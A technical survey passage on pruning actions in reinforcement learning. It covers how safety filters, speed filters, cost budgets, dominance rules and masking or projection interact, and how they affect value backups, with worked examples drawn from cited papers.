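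They then set the cost of one of the two actions to zero, and the computation kept the branch. If a speed filter had deleted that action, the computation would have excluded the branch and left the agent with 0.4.

### How much data it takes to rule out an unsafe action

The agents in these experiments don't know the costs or the transitions in advance. To avoid ruling out safe actions, Zuo and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a margin from each action's observed average cost and considers only next states that the agent has already seen. With high probability, the resulting list contains every safe action, along with some unsafe ones that the agent hasn't yet ruled out.

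Such a list can supply upper bounds for the joint test because it permits every safe policy, but it can't supply lower bounds because the best policy it permits may be unsafe. Lower bounds need a list that contains only actions proved safe. Experience alone cannot prove an action safe, because a rare bad outcome may not have happened yet. Zuo and colleagues cite earlier work by Shi and colleagues (2023) that avoids this problem by assuming that the agent knows which transitions are possible and has a safe region to start from.

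Ruling out an unsafe action can take many trials. Zuo and colleagues measure the difficulty with a number κ. If the action's own cost exceeds the threshold by Δ, κ is 1/Δ². If the action is unsafe only because it leads with probability p to a state that isn't viable, κ is the sum of the κ values of all the actions in that state, divided by p. (If there are several such states, the easiest one counts.)

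They then prove a lower bound for a family of tree-shaped problems. Consider any rule that removes the unsafe action with probability at least 1 − δ, and that removes it with probability at most δ in closely matched problems where the action is safe. Before removing the action, the agent must on average take it at least

(κ / 32) × ln(1 / (2δ))

times. Suppose an action leads one time in 20 to a state with two actions, each of which exceeds the threshold by 0.2. Each of the two has a κ of 25, so the earlier action has a κ of 50 / 0.05 = 1,000. With δ = 0.05, the agent needs at least 72 trials on average.

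Actual numbers can be much higher. In a similar problem with the same probability and cost gap, Zuo and colleagues' algorithm took the unsafe action about 932 times before excluding it. When the action led to the bad state 40% of the time instead of 5%, about 117 trials were enough. The agent visited the bad state 46.5 times on average in both cases, so the extra trials came from waiting for a rare outcome. Reducing the cost gap from 0.3 to 0.1, with the probability fixed at 20%, also increased the number of trials from about 127 to 1,057.

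The joint test removes no actions in a state until someone knows a safe policy from there. A state that isn't viable has no safe policy, so the test never removes any of its actions, and the agent has to rule out every one. Deleting some of them as suboptimal would let the agent finish sooner, but if one of the deleted actions was safe, the state was viable after all and the agent has excluded a safe route. If ruling out every action takes too many unsafe trials, the engineer needs another source of knowledge, such as a model of the environment.

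### Options whose safety is still uncertain

Measuring rewards and hazards can also take different amounts of data, so a learner may finish comparing rewards before it knows which options are allowed. The simplest such setting is a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses from the same options and receives a random reward each time.

Even-Dar and colleagues analyse successive elimination, in which the agent tries every remaining option once per round and drops any option whose average reward is clearly below the highest. If an option is worse than the best one by Δ, the agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² trials, times a logarithmic factor, to drop it. Their problem has no safety rule, but we can easily add one by giving each option an unknown hazard rate and setting the limit at 0.5.

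| Option | Average reward | Hazard rate | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | no |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | yes |

Ordinary successive elimination compares the rewards of B and C with A's. The smaller gap is 0.3, so it needs on the order of 11 trials of each action to drop both. Establishing that A exceeds the hazard limit takes on the order of 100 trials, because the excess is only 0.1. The agent therefore discards B and C, the only allowed options, long before it learns that A is forbidden.

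The joint test prevents this by letting the agent drop an option as inferior only if the better option is known to be allowed. B's hazard rate is 0.3 below the limit, so the agent can confirm fairly quickly that B is allowed. It can then use B to eliminate C, but it keeps B until it finds a better allowed option. The agent drops A once it has enough data on A's hazard rate, which leaves only B. B has the same role here as the safe policy behind L(s) in a sequential problem.

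### One blocked list for both purposes

Politowicz and colleagues put unsafe and suboptimal actions on a single blocked list instead of filtering them separately. They consider only deterministic problems, and their method relies on the assumption that an unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest possible reward.

They wrote the blocked lists by hand for three tasks:

- In the pole-balancing task, if the pole leans more than 3 degrees and is still falling, the agent may not push the cart away from the direction of the fall.
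- In a driving simulator, a car more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge may not steer further towards the edge.
- In the game *Flappy Bird*, the bird must flap if it is below the gap between the pipes and must not flap if it is above it.

In the driving task, the agent with the blocked list learned to stay on the road in 40 episodes, while an agent without the list struggled to find a solution. In *Flappy Bird*, the blocked list reduced training from 1,750 to 1,550 episodes, saving more than 20 hours. Each result comes from five runs.

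These blocked lists don't literally satisfy the assumption. The pole-balancing episode ends only at 12 degrees, so a wrong push at 4 degrees earns the normal reward and the episode continues. The driving task has the same mismatch, because the penalty comes only when the car leaves the road. I think the lists work because they never block both directions at once. A pole cannot fall left and right at the same time, so the agent always has an action available, usually a sensible one.

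The assumption can also hold literally without protecting the agent, because Politowicz and colleagues judge safety one step at a time. They acknowledge that their shield cannot help once an earlier action has made harm inevitable. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for entering the corridor, but every action at s1 is now unsafe and ends the episode with a reward of 0. *Ramp* earns 1 and *drive* earns 5. The assumption still holds, because unsafe actions end the episode and earn less than every safe step.

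If safety is ignored, the best plan is to enter the corridor and crash, which returns 10, compared with 6 for the ramp. The merged list therefore blocks *ramp* as suboptimal and every action at s1 as unsafe. It keeps *corridor* because that action is part of the optimal plan and causes no harm itself. The robot enters the corridor and has no allowed actions left, even though the ramp was safe.

The backward computation would have shown that s1 is not viable, so *corridor* is unsafe. But *corridor* earns 10 and doesn't end the episode, so the assumption is false under this definition of safety.

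A merged list is sound if, in every viable state, each action that the backward computation rejects has an upper bound on its value below the value of a known safe policy. The engineer can check this condition directly. When it holds, the best action in a viable state is always safe, even if the planner ignores the safety rule. Values computed without the rule then equal the safe values in these states, and an exact speed filter removes only actions that are worse than a safe alternative.

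### When "safe" means no worse than before

Some research uses bounds to prune actions but defines "safe" differently. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) study an agent that can learn only from a fixed record of an existing policy's behaviour. They call a new policy safe if, with high probability, its expected return is no more than a small margin below that of the existing policy.

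Their pruning uses only the rewards and the set of possible transitions, so it needs no data. For each state, they calculate a worst-case value by assuming that every action leads to the worst of its possible next states, and a best-case value by assuming that it leads to the best. They remove an action if its best-case value is below the state's worst-case value. In one of their examples, a state has a worst-case value of 0 and one of its actions has a best-case value of about −182, so they can remove that action whatever the transition probabilities are.

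Engelen and colleagues also show when an action can be pruned even if its best-case value equals the state's worst-case value. If some policy guarantees the worst-case value and is certain to take a transition that improves on it, the state's true value must be strictly higher than its worst-case value, so the action is suboptimal.

This pruning reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude in two of five benchmarks and had no effect in the other three. A more precise version uses an algebraic solver. One solver took six hours to establish that it could not remove a single action, and another ran out of time after 12 hours.

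Speed and safety cannot conflict here as they do for the delivery robot, because both concern the same return. A policy is safe if it does at least as well as the existing one, and the best policy does, so pruning that keeps the best policy also keeps a safe one. A rule against collisions is not tied to the return in this way. Under such a rule, worst-case values computed over all actions could depend on an unsafe action.

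The bounds are still useful under a hard rule. A classical shield also needs to know only which transitions are possible, so an engineer can compute the shield first and then calculate worst-case values over the actions it allows. Each of these values comes from a safe policy, so it is a valid lower bound for the joint test. The best-case values can include all actions or only the safe ones. The engineer can then prune before measuring any probabilities, but the filter will remove few actions in states where even the best safe action has a small chance of turning out badly.

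## Pruning when safety is a cost budget

The joint test works only with a hard rule, but many safety requirements limit a total instead, such as the expected wear on a rover's wheels over a whole mission. Whether an action keeps the total within the limit then depends on the agent's other actions.

### A cap on expected total cost

A constrained Markov decision process gives each action a cost as well as a reward, and adds a cost budget B. Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π from the starting state, and C(π) its expected total cost. The task is to

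maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ B

A policy is safe if C(π) ≤ B. The cap applies to an average, so a safe policy may exceed B in some runs.

Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, write the problem as a linear program for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Its variables are the probabilities q(h, s, a) that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. Expected return is the sum of q times reward, and expected cost is the sum of q times cost. One set of constraints keeps the probabilities consistent from one step to the next. The budget is a single further constraint that covers every action in every state at every step, so nobody can check it one state at a time.

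### Two affordable plans that cannot be combined

Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to one of two rooms with equal probability. In either room the robot can work fast, for a reward of 10 at a cost of 8, or slowly, for a reward of 6 at a cost of 2. The budget is 5.

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 10 | 8 |
| fast | slow | 8 | 5 |
| slow | fast | 8 | 5 |
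| slow | slow | 6 | 2 |

"Fast in room 1, slow in room 2" is a safe policy and earns 10 in room 1, more than *slow* can, so the joint test deletes *slow* there. "Slow in room 1, fast in room 2" is also safe and earns 10 in room 2, so the test deletes *slow* there too. The robot can then only work fast, at an expected cost of 8. Both lower bounds came from safe policies, but each policy keeps its cost down by working slowly in the room where the other works fast.

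A filter that took every lower bound from the same safe policy would keep that policy but could delete a better one. If fast work in room 2 earned 14, the best safe policy would be slow in room 1 and fast in room 2, for a return of 10. A filter that took its bounds from "fast in room 1, slow in room 2" would delete *slow* in room 1, and the best remaining safe policy would return 8.

A safety filter that applies the budget to each room separately makes the opposite mistake. It deletes *fast* in both rooms because 8 exceeds 5, and the return falls from 8 to 6.

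*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the best policy looks reckless partway through. A rover has a cost budget of 5. It can take a detour around some caves, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, or drive up to the caves and look for rocks before choosing a tunnel. Driving over rocks costs 10. Half the time, the rover's observation makes it 80% likely that tunnel A is rocky, so its expected cost is 8. Otherwise the probability is 20% and the expected cost is 2. The reward for taking tunnel A is 12 in both cases.

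A rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 and earns 12. The detour also costs 5 but earns only 10, so always taking tunnel A is optimal. The rover therefore drives on even in the half of runs where it sees signs of rocks, at an expected cost of 8, although another action there would stay within the budget of 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

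The planner cannot tell whether tunnel A fits the budget after a bad observation without knowing what the rover does after a good one. If the rover incurred a cost of 3 instead of 2 in the good case, the total would be 5.5, and tunnel A would no longer fit the budget of 5. Replanning after the observation doesn't help. With a budget of 5 remaining, the rover switches to the lower-cost action and gives up the reward that justified approaching the caves. In simulation, replanning earned an average reward of 6.12, below the 10 available from the detour.

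### A budget that shrinks along the way

Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the budget again after every step. The remaining budget d starts at B, and after each step

d(next) = (d − c) / γ

where c is the expected cost of that step, given what the agent had observed. (Dividing by γ allows for discounting.) From every point it can reach, the policy's expected future cost must be at most d. Driving up to the caves is free, so the rover still has 5 left when it makes its observation. Tunnel A at 8 is then too expensive, and the best policy is the detour. The stricter requirement lowers the return from 12 to 10.

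This requirement makes pruning easier because savings in one branch can no longer pay for spending in another. Once the remaining budget is part of the state, the agent can plan for each branch separately. Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, builds a tree of possible histories, with upper and lower bounds on reward and cost at each point. It prunes in four cases:

- It removes a point if even the lower bound on future cost exceeds the remaining budget.
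- It removes an action if the upper bound on its reward is below the lower bound for another action that provably stays within the budget from then on.
- It removes an action if that action could lead to a removed point.
- It removes a point if no actions remain there.

The second case uses the joint test with "safe" replaced by "provably within the remaining budget". The initial upper bounds on reward come from the problem without a budget, and the initial lower bounds come from a policy that minimizes cost. The replacement may cost more than the action it replaces, as long as it fits the remaining budget, because any budget saved here would not be available to other branches.

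Proving that an action stays within the budget forever requires an upper bound on all later costs. If the low-cost policy incurs a cost of at most m per step, its total discounted cost is at most m / (1 − γ). With m = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, that total is at most 2, so the policy will stay within any remaining budget of at least 2. This bound is conservative, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ARCS may never finish on some problems.

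They compared ARCS with CGCP, a near-optimal method for the ordinary cap. A run counts as over budget if its remaining budget falls below zero.

| Problem | Budget | Reward, CGCP | Runs over budget, CGCP | Reward, ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 5 | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
| Three tunnels | 1 | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |
| Rock sampling, smaller map | 1 | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, larger map | 1 | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |

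ARCS stayed within budget in every run on these problems. The large loss in the last row may be partly due to slow search. When Ho and colleagues raised the budget on the smaller map so high that it no longer mattered, ARCS found a policy worth 14.9 in five minutes, while an ordinary planner found one worth 23.9.

### No worse in reward and no worse in cost

Under the ordinary cap, a replacement must not raise expected cost, as in the earlier screen for a limit on total harm. Suppose a policy reaches state s with probability p and takes action a there. If the designer replaces a and what follows it with a′ and what follows that, the expected return changes by p times the difference in reward, and the expected cost by p times the difference in cost. (With discounting, both changes shrink by the same factor.)

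If a′ earns at least as much and costs no more, the new policy is still within the budget and at least as good, whatever p is and whatever the agent spends elsewhere. If a′ costs more, the exchange breaks the cap for any policy that had already used its whole budget. Unless the designer can prove that some budget is always left over, the rule is therefore:

*A speed filter may remove a in favour of a′ only if every continuation after a has a match after a′ that earns at least as much and costs no more.*

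The rule has to cover every continuation because an action can lead to several combinations of reward and cost. Suppose that after action a the agent can choose a plan that earns 10 at a cost of 8 or one that earns 6 at a cost of 2, while after a′ it can only earn 11 at a cost of 8. Comparing the best rewards would favour a′, but a policy that has to keep its cost low here needs the lower-cost plan that a allows.

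In the two rooms, *fast* has a higher reward and *slow* has a lower cost, so neither can replace the other and the filter keeps both. Any removal the rule allows stays valid if the budget B changes, because the comparison doesn't use B. As with earlier dominance rules, actions that tie on both reward and cost need a fixed tie-breaker.

A mask can keep a safe policy and still allow unsafe ones. With both actions available in both rooms, the robot can choose *fast* twice, for a total cost of 8. If a mask leaves the agent free to choose, the designer has to check the allowed combination of choices with the highest total cost.

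Song and Marrero do the equivalent for lost reward by testing their lists of treatments against the least favourable sequence of choices. With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health), they could certify a choice of treatments for 93.6% of about 32 million adults who had several admissible options. Lists built without allowing for uncertain forecasts met the limit for only 0.2%. The check can be hard to compute. When the uncertainty in rewards and transitions is independent for each state and action, finding a model in which the loss exceeds the limit is NP-hard, even if each list contains only one action.

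### The same rule for routes

Route planners use this comparison in the resource-constrained shortest path problem, which is to find the lowest-cost route that stays within limits on resources such as time or battery charge. In that field, "cost" means the quantity to minimise, and what this section calls cost is a resource.

*A parallel pull labelling algorithm for the resource constrained shortest path problem* (Petersen and Spoorendonk, 2025) describes the standard method. The planner extends partial routes one leg at a time and stores each as a label, which records where the route ends, its cost so far and its use of each resource. One label dominates another at the same place if every feasible way of finishing the second route is also feasible for the first, at no greater total cost. The planner can't list every way of finishing, so it checks a sufficient condition, which is that the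 first label is no higher in cost or in use of any resource. If two labels are identical, the planner keeps only one.

Leaving a resource out of the comparison can remove every feasible route. Suppose an electric van has 10 units of charge and two ways to reach a junction:

| Route to the junction | Cost | Charge used | Total cost | Total charge used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| motorway | 3 | 8 | 5 | 12 |
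| back road | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The last leg adds a cost of 2 and uses 4 units of charge. A planner that compares only cost discards the back road at the junction, then finds that the motorway route needs 12 units and reports that no route exists. If the comparison includes charge, neither label dominates the other, so the planner keeps both and the van takes the back road for a total cost of 7. Comparing labels correctly requires the planner to store more of them.

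The sufficient condition assumes that having used less of a resource on arrival never leads to having used more later. Petersen and Spoorendonk therefore exclude resets, such as a driver's daily hours returning to zero. If a rest at nine hours resets the count, a driver who has used nine hours on arrival may be better placed than one who has used eight.

The rule also fails when there are minimum requirements. In an example in *BORWin* (2026), two partial routes reach the same place after using 10 and 15 units of a resource, and the next leg uses 6. The destination's limits allow a total of 21 but not 16, which is too low, so the route that used less fails. The rule holds again if the route that is kept has already met the minimum at every place it could still reach. A safety requirement such as "disinfect for at least 20 minutes" would need the same condition.

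According to *Machine-learning-based arc selection for constrained shortest path problems in column generation* (2022), whether a dominance rule is valid depends closely on the problem variant and on how each leg consumes resources.

### When the replacement is a gamble

Sometimes no single action can replace another, but a random choice between two actions can. Suppose an agent makes one decision with a budget of 5:

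| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10 |
| b | 4 | 0 |
| c | 5 | 4 |

Neither a nor b can replace c on its own, since a costs more and b earns less. But an agent that plays a with probability 0.4 and b otherwise earns an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, which is more than c earns, at the same expected cost of 4. So a speed filter can drop c if the agent may randomise and the budget caps expected cost. The best policy then plays a and b with probability 0.5 each, for an expected return of 7 at an expected cost of 5.

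If the agent must choose one action, c is the best one within the budget, and dropping it lowers the return from 5 to 4. The loss is the same if every single choice must cost at most 5, because the gamble sometimes plays a, which costs 10. The speed filter would already have removed c because a gamble that includes a could replace it, and a safety filter would then remove a, leaving only b. The delivery robot had the same problem, but here the missing replacement is a gamble.

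A designer can build this removal into a filter without deciding to randomise. Many learning methods give cost a weight λ and maximise reward minus λ times cost. Action c beats b only if λ is below 0.25 and beats a only if λ is above 0.83, so it loses to one of them at every λ. A filter that ranks actions by this score therefore always deletes c.

An optimal policy rarely needs to randomise, though. Zhou and colleagues use an older result that a problem with N budgets has an optimal policy that randomises in at most N places, where a place is a state at a particular step. The proof shows that with H steps and S states, the linear program has an optimal solution with at most HS + N nonzero variables. One action in each place accounts for HS of them, which leaves at most N for additional actions. With ten steps, 20 states, five actions and one budget, an optimal policy needs at most 201 of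 the 1,000 combinations of step, state and action, so a speed filter could in principle delete about 80% of them.

If any policy meets the requirement under Ho and colleagues' shrinking budget, some optimal policy doesn't randomise. Playing a would leave a budget of −5, so the gamble is not allowed and the filter has to keep c.

### Learning which actions can go

Zhou and colleagues turn the result about rare gambles into a learning algorithm. Their agent doesn't know the rewards, costs or transitions in advance. It uses an existing learner, Triple-Q, which prices costs and adjusts the price as it observes violations. The pruning stage has three parts:

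1. The agent runs Triple-Q several times from scratch and deletes actions that were rare in at least half of the runs.
2. It tests each remaining action by running Triple-Q with and without it. If the average reward barely changes and the constraints still hold, it deletes the action.
3. If it can't delete an action, it tests whether that action is enough by itself in that state and step.

The agent repeats each comparison and takes a majority vote. It then learns how often to use each of the few remaining policies, which in the example above means finding the 0.5.

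Zhou and colleagues prove the one-optimal promise for their method. After enough episodes, with high probability, the remaining list contains an optimal policy, and removing any more actions would leave none. The proof assumes that at least one policy meets the constraints with a margin, and that removing every optimal policy always lowers the reward, or breaks a constraint, by at least a fixed amount.

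The first part of the pruning stage can delete too many actions. In a state that the learner seldom visits, every action is rare, so the rule as written deletes them all. The proof also covers each deletion separately, but the agent deletes actions in a batch. If three actions were interchangeable and Triple-Q settled on a different one in each run, each would be rare in about two-thirds of the runs and the agent would delete all three. Testing actions one at a time on the current list, as the second part does, avoids this.

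The number of episodes needed can also be very large. The second part treats two average rewards as equal if they differ by at most 4 / K^0.03, where K sets the length of training. This margin is about 2.5 when K is four million, and falls to 0.1 only when K reaches roughly 10^53. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is. In a small test problem, the learned policy met its constraint and earned a return of 1.561, where the best possible was 1.573. In a grid world with a cost budget of 0.5, the learned policy's cost was 0.499. Each policy randomised in only one place, which matches the theory for a single constraint.

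Zuo and colleagues cite a related approach by Jiang and Ye (2024), which analyses the linear program's optimal basis, the set of variables that an optimal solution may use. Zuo and colleagues' own limit applies to each decision, so staying below it at one step cannot make up for exceeding it at another. With a limit of 5 per decision, the robot in the two rooms would have to work slowly in both, but a designer could again judge each room separately.

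*Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) studies a still simpler rule, in which the agent permanently drops an action once it violates any constraint. The benchmark contains only actions that satisfy every constraint in every round, so the rule never removes one of them. In the one-step example with a limit of 5 per round, the agent would drop action a after its first violation and settle on action c, for a return of 5. If a speed filter had already dropped c in favour of the gamble, the agent's return would be 4.

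## Keeping value estimates correct under both filters

Even if both filters leave the best safe policy available, the agent may not find it. The agent chooses actions by their estimated values, and these estimates depend on which actions were used to calculate them.

### A backup finds the optimum of its own action list

Most planners and learners compute values with backups. A backup replaces the estimate for an action with its reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

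Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σⱼ P(j | s, a) max Q(j, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ on some list D(j). A learner that doesn't know P moves its estimate partway towards the same quantity, computed for the next state it observed.

Si and Wei (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* that repeated backups converge to the highest value any policy can achieve with actions from D, provided γ is below 1 and the lists are never empty. If two sets of estimates differ by at most x, they differ by at most γx after a backup, because changing each entry by at most x changes the maximum by at most x. Therefore, only one set of values can stay unchanged by a backup. A policy that picks the maximising action from D in every state achieves these values, and no other policy limited to D achieves more. *β-DQN* (2025) gives a corresponding proof for a learner that stores its values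 in a table and masks its backups.

This can happen even without a written list. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a method that never takes an action its initial policy gave zero probability, and its values converge to the optimum over the remaining actions.

Convergence therefore doesn't show that the list was right. For the delivery robot, the estimate for s0 can settle on very different numbers:

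| Actions in the backup | Value of s1 | Value of s0 | Return with the shield running |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe actions | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Safe actions except *ramp* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe actions except *ramp* and *back out* | undefined | depends on the code | stuck at s1 |

Values computed over too many actions can be too high but never too low, as with the upper bounds in the joint test. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) uses this for an agent that doesn't yet know its mask. The agent plans with every action that at least one plausible mask allows. Its estimate is at least as high as the optimal value under any of these masks, and can be higher than all of those values because there may be no single mask that allows every action it plans with.

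The backup stays correct as long as the speed filter keeps one best safe action in each viable state, even if it drops other good actions. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) calls the difference between a backup over a short list of actions and one over a fuller list the action-restriction gap. A state has a gap only if the fuller list contains an action better than every action on the short list.

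### A shorter list for choosing than for backing up

Some designs deliberately use one list of actions for choosing and another for value backups. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) trains an agent to fly a simulated aircraft with 20 actions, which combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. A safety mask removes actions that break a physical limit or lead to a state that isn't viable. To keep the controls smooth, the agent chooses only among safe actions close to its previous command, and considers more distant safe actions if there are none nearby. The backups consider every action the safety mask allows.

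Rastgoftar's reason is that values should reflect everything the aircraft can safely do. This keeps unsafe actions out of the values, but they can still include a sudden change of throttle that the selection rule won't permit, because the aircraft must also choose from nearby commands at the next step. Similarly, if the delivery robot's speed filter removed *ramp* when the robot chose an action but not during the backup, s0 would get a value of 6 and the robot would collect 1.

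The wider list is right if the restriction is temporary, such as one that applies only during training. If the restriction is permanent, the backup should use the list the agent will choose from. For the aircraft, the state would then have to include the previous command, because that command determines the next list.

The agent chooses an action using the current state's mask, but the backup needs the next state's mask. A learner that stores experience for later use therefore has to store the next state's mask too, and recompute it if either filter changes.

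### What the code does with an empty list

When both filters run on the robot, no actions are left at s1. The maximum over an empty list is undefined, so the programmer has to choose a value for s1, perhaps without noticing. *Corridor* is the only action left at s0, so s0 gets the same value.

| Treatment of the empty list | Value of s0 |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Minus infinity | −∞ |
| *Back out* as the default action | 1 |
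| *Push* as the default action | 10 |
| No update | the initial estimate |

A program that treats a state without actions as the normal end of an episode gives that state a value of zero. This can make a dead end look attractive. Suppose we subtract 7 from each final reward, so that *push* earns 3, *back out* −6 and *drive* −1. If the speed filter deletes only *back out*, *corridor* appears to be worth 0 and *ramp* is worth −1, so the robot turns into the corridor and gets stuck. With the original rewards, the robot would choose *ramp* under the same code, so a test on those rewards would not reveal the error.

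A value of minus infinity correctly marks a state with no safe continuation, and the agent avoids *corridor* if it still has *ramp*. But zero times infinity is undefined in computer arithmetic, so a transition with probability zero can corrupt the estimate. If a learner averages old and new estimates, an estimate of minus infinity also never changes. Programmers can use a large negative number instead, such as −10⁹, but then a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the state lowers a value by 1,000. That may be acceptable for a real hazard, but not for a state that has no actions left only because the speed filter deleted its safe exit.

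A default action can restore an unsafe one that was filtered out. If every action at s1 scores minus infinity, many routines for finding the maximum return the first action on the list, which may be *push*. Si and Wei's recommender system falls back on the action with the best score when none passes its threshold. This suits a recommender with no safety rule, but at s1 the action with the best score could be *push*. Si and Wei still count the empty list as a filter failure, even if the fallback turns out to be good.

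If a certified backup controller will take over, the value update should use the value of what that controller does. The resulting value of 1 at s0 is accurate for this robot, though still 5 below the safe optimum.

### Crediting the proposed or the executed action

A shield that replaces actions raises a separate problem, because the learner can record the reward under either the proposed action or the executed one. For example, the robot might propose *push* at s1 and receive 1 after the shield executes *back out* instead.

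If the agent records the reward under *push*, its estimate for *push* falls to 1. This estimate is correct as long as the shield is running, because proposing *push* earns 1. An unmasked backup then gives values of 1 at s1 and 6 at s0.

If the learner records the reward under *back out*, nothing corrects the estimate for *push*. An estimate of 10 from earlier training without a shield would remain, and an unmasked backup would keep using it, so the robot would keep entering the corridor. Learning from the executed action, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises, therefore requires a backup that considers only actions the shield would execute.

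Recording rewards under proposed actions can cause a speed filter to delete a safe action. *Push* and *back out* now have the same estimated value, 1, so a filter that breaks ties by list position may delete *back out* and keep *push*. If the shield then selects replacements from the pruned list, it will have none available. The speed filter should therefore exclude unsafe proposals from its comparisons, and the shield should select replacements from the full list of safe actions.

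Krasowski and colleagues compared these ways of recording rewards on a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. The best results came from recording the reward under the proposed action and subtracting a penalty whenever that action was unsafe. Recording the reward under the executed action helped when the shield substituted the nearest safe action, but hurt when it substituted a random one. The harm was clearest for PPO, which assumes its data come from its current policy.

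In principle, such a penalty leaves the optimum unchanged, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing an optimal safe action. If the software also applies the penalty when the speed filter changes an action, this holds only if some optimal safe action passes both filters unchanged.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Projection means executing the safe action nearest to the agent's proposal. The three methods differ in how much they compute and how they can distort values.

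| Method | Computation for each decision | How values can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Check every action | The backup uses a different mask |
| Replacement | Find one safe action | The learner credits the wrong action |
| Projection | Solve an optimisation problem | Many proposals share one value |

Replacement is comparatively simple to build, yet it gave the best average performance on Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimisation problem without a solution. It also tended to choose actions at the edge of the safe set, which left few safe actions at the next step. Masking works well with a discrete list of actions. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues' version rescales the agent's output to fit a box of safe values that must have the same centre as the full range. They tested only stabilisation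 tasks, so the ranking may not hold for tasks where the best actions lie close to danger.

A speed filter can leave a gap in the set of allowed actions, which is a problem for projection because it picks the allowed action nearest to the proposed one. Suppose every steering angle from −30 to 30 degrees is safe, and the speed filter removes those between −5 and 5. A proposal of 0 is then equally close to −5 and 5, and a tiny change in the proposal can switch the car from one to the other. Projection methods usually avoid this by requiring the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members.

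### Should the safeguard belong to the policy or the environment?

Learners with continuous actions often have an actor that proposes an action and a critic that estimates its value. The actor shifts its proposals in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of adding a projection to such a learner.

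If the projection is part of the environment, the critic estimates the value of the proposed action and learns the effect of the projection from experience. If the projection is part of the policy, the critic estimates the value of the executed action, and the learner also calculates how changing the proposed action would change the executed one.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal values. For some algorithms with randomised policies, even the individual updates are identical. The designs differ when the actor is deterministic, because of an effect the researchers call action aliasing.

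Suppose torques up to 5 are safe, 3 is best, and the actor proposes 9. The projection reduces this to 5, as it would a proposal of 6 or 8. If the projection is part of the environment, an accurate critic assigns all these proposals the same value, so the actor's gradient is zero. If the projection is part of the policy, the gradient is also zero, because a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed torque. In either design, the actor can keep proposing 9 while the robot applies 5. An inaccurate critic may happen to push the actor in a useful direction in the first design, but not in the second, where the gradient is zero whatever values the critic assigns.

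A penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions moves unsafe proposals toward the safe range. If the agent proposes 9 and the executed action is 5, the distance is 4, and the penalty shrinks as the proposal approaches 5. Once the proposal is inside the safe range, the critic can guide it to 3.

In experiments with a deterministic actor, the environment design performed clearly better on a quadrotor, a navigation task and a home energy system, while the policy design performed slightly better on a pendulum. Several training runs with the policy design failed to converge. Markgraf and colleagues then added penalties to both designs, testing two versions for the policy design. At least one of these versions matched or beat the environment design on every task, but the policy design took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The environment design therefore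 seems the better default, especially for someone adding a safeguard to an existing learner.

In both designs, a speed filter can go wrong by relying on the critic's estimates. In the environment design, the critic gives an unsafe proposal the same value as the safe action that replaces it. In the policy design, the critic trains only on safe actions, so its estimates for unsafe ones are unreliable.

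### When a safety filter doesn't lower the best return

Engineers often assume that a safety filter costs performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not cost anything compared with the best safe policy. Apart from some technical requirements, their theorem assumes that:

- every training episode starts in a viable state;
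- rewards are bounded, future rewards are discounted, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time;
- the filter always outputs a safe action;
- the filter leaves every safe action unchanged.

The agent then never leaves the viable states, even while learning. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems also converges here if its usual conditions still hold, such as trying actions often enough. If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible value in the filtered environment, applying the same filter to its actions gives a safe policy within ε of the best safe value.

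The proof compares a backup that takes the maximum over all proposals after filtering with one that takes it over the safe actions. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so both maxima are over the same actions. The backups are therefore identical and converge to the same values. At s1, for example, the filter changes *push* to *back out* and leaves *back out* as it is, so s1 is worth 1 and s0 is worth 6.

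Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in two tasks, with five runs per method. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it followed a circle inside a walled square. A filter that simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each action allowed no safety violations in training. A filter based on a learned safety estimate allowed some, but fewer than the two unfiltered methods. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

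These results support the practical advice more than they test the theorem. Both filters were approximations, so they may have blocked some safe actions. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds for the learned filter and kept the one with the best returns and fewest violations.

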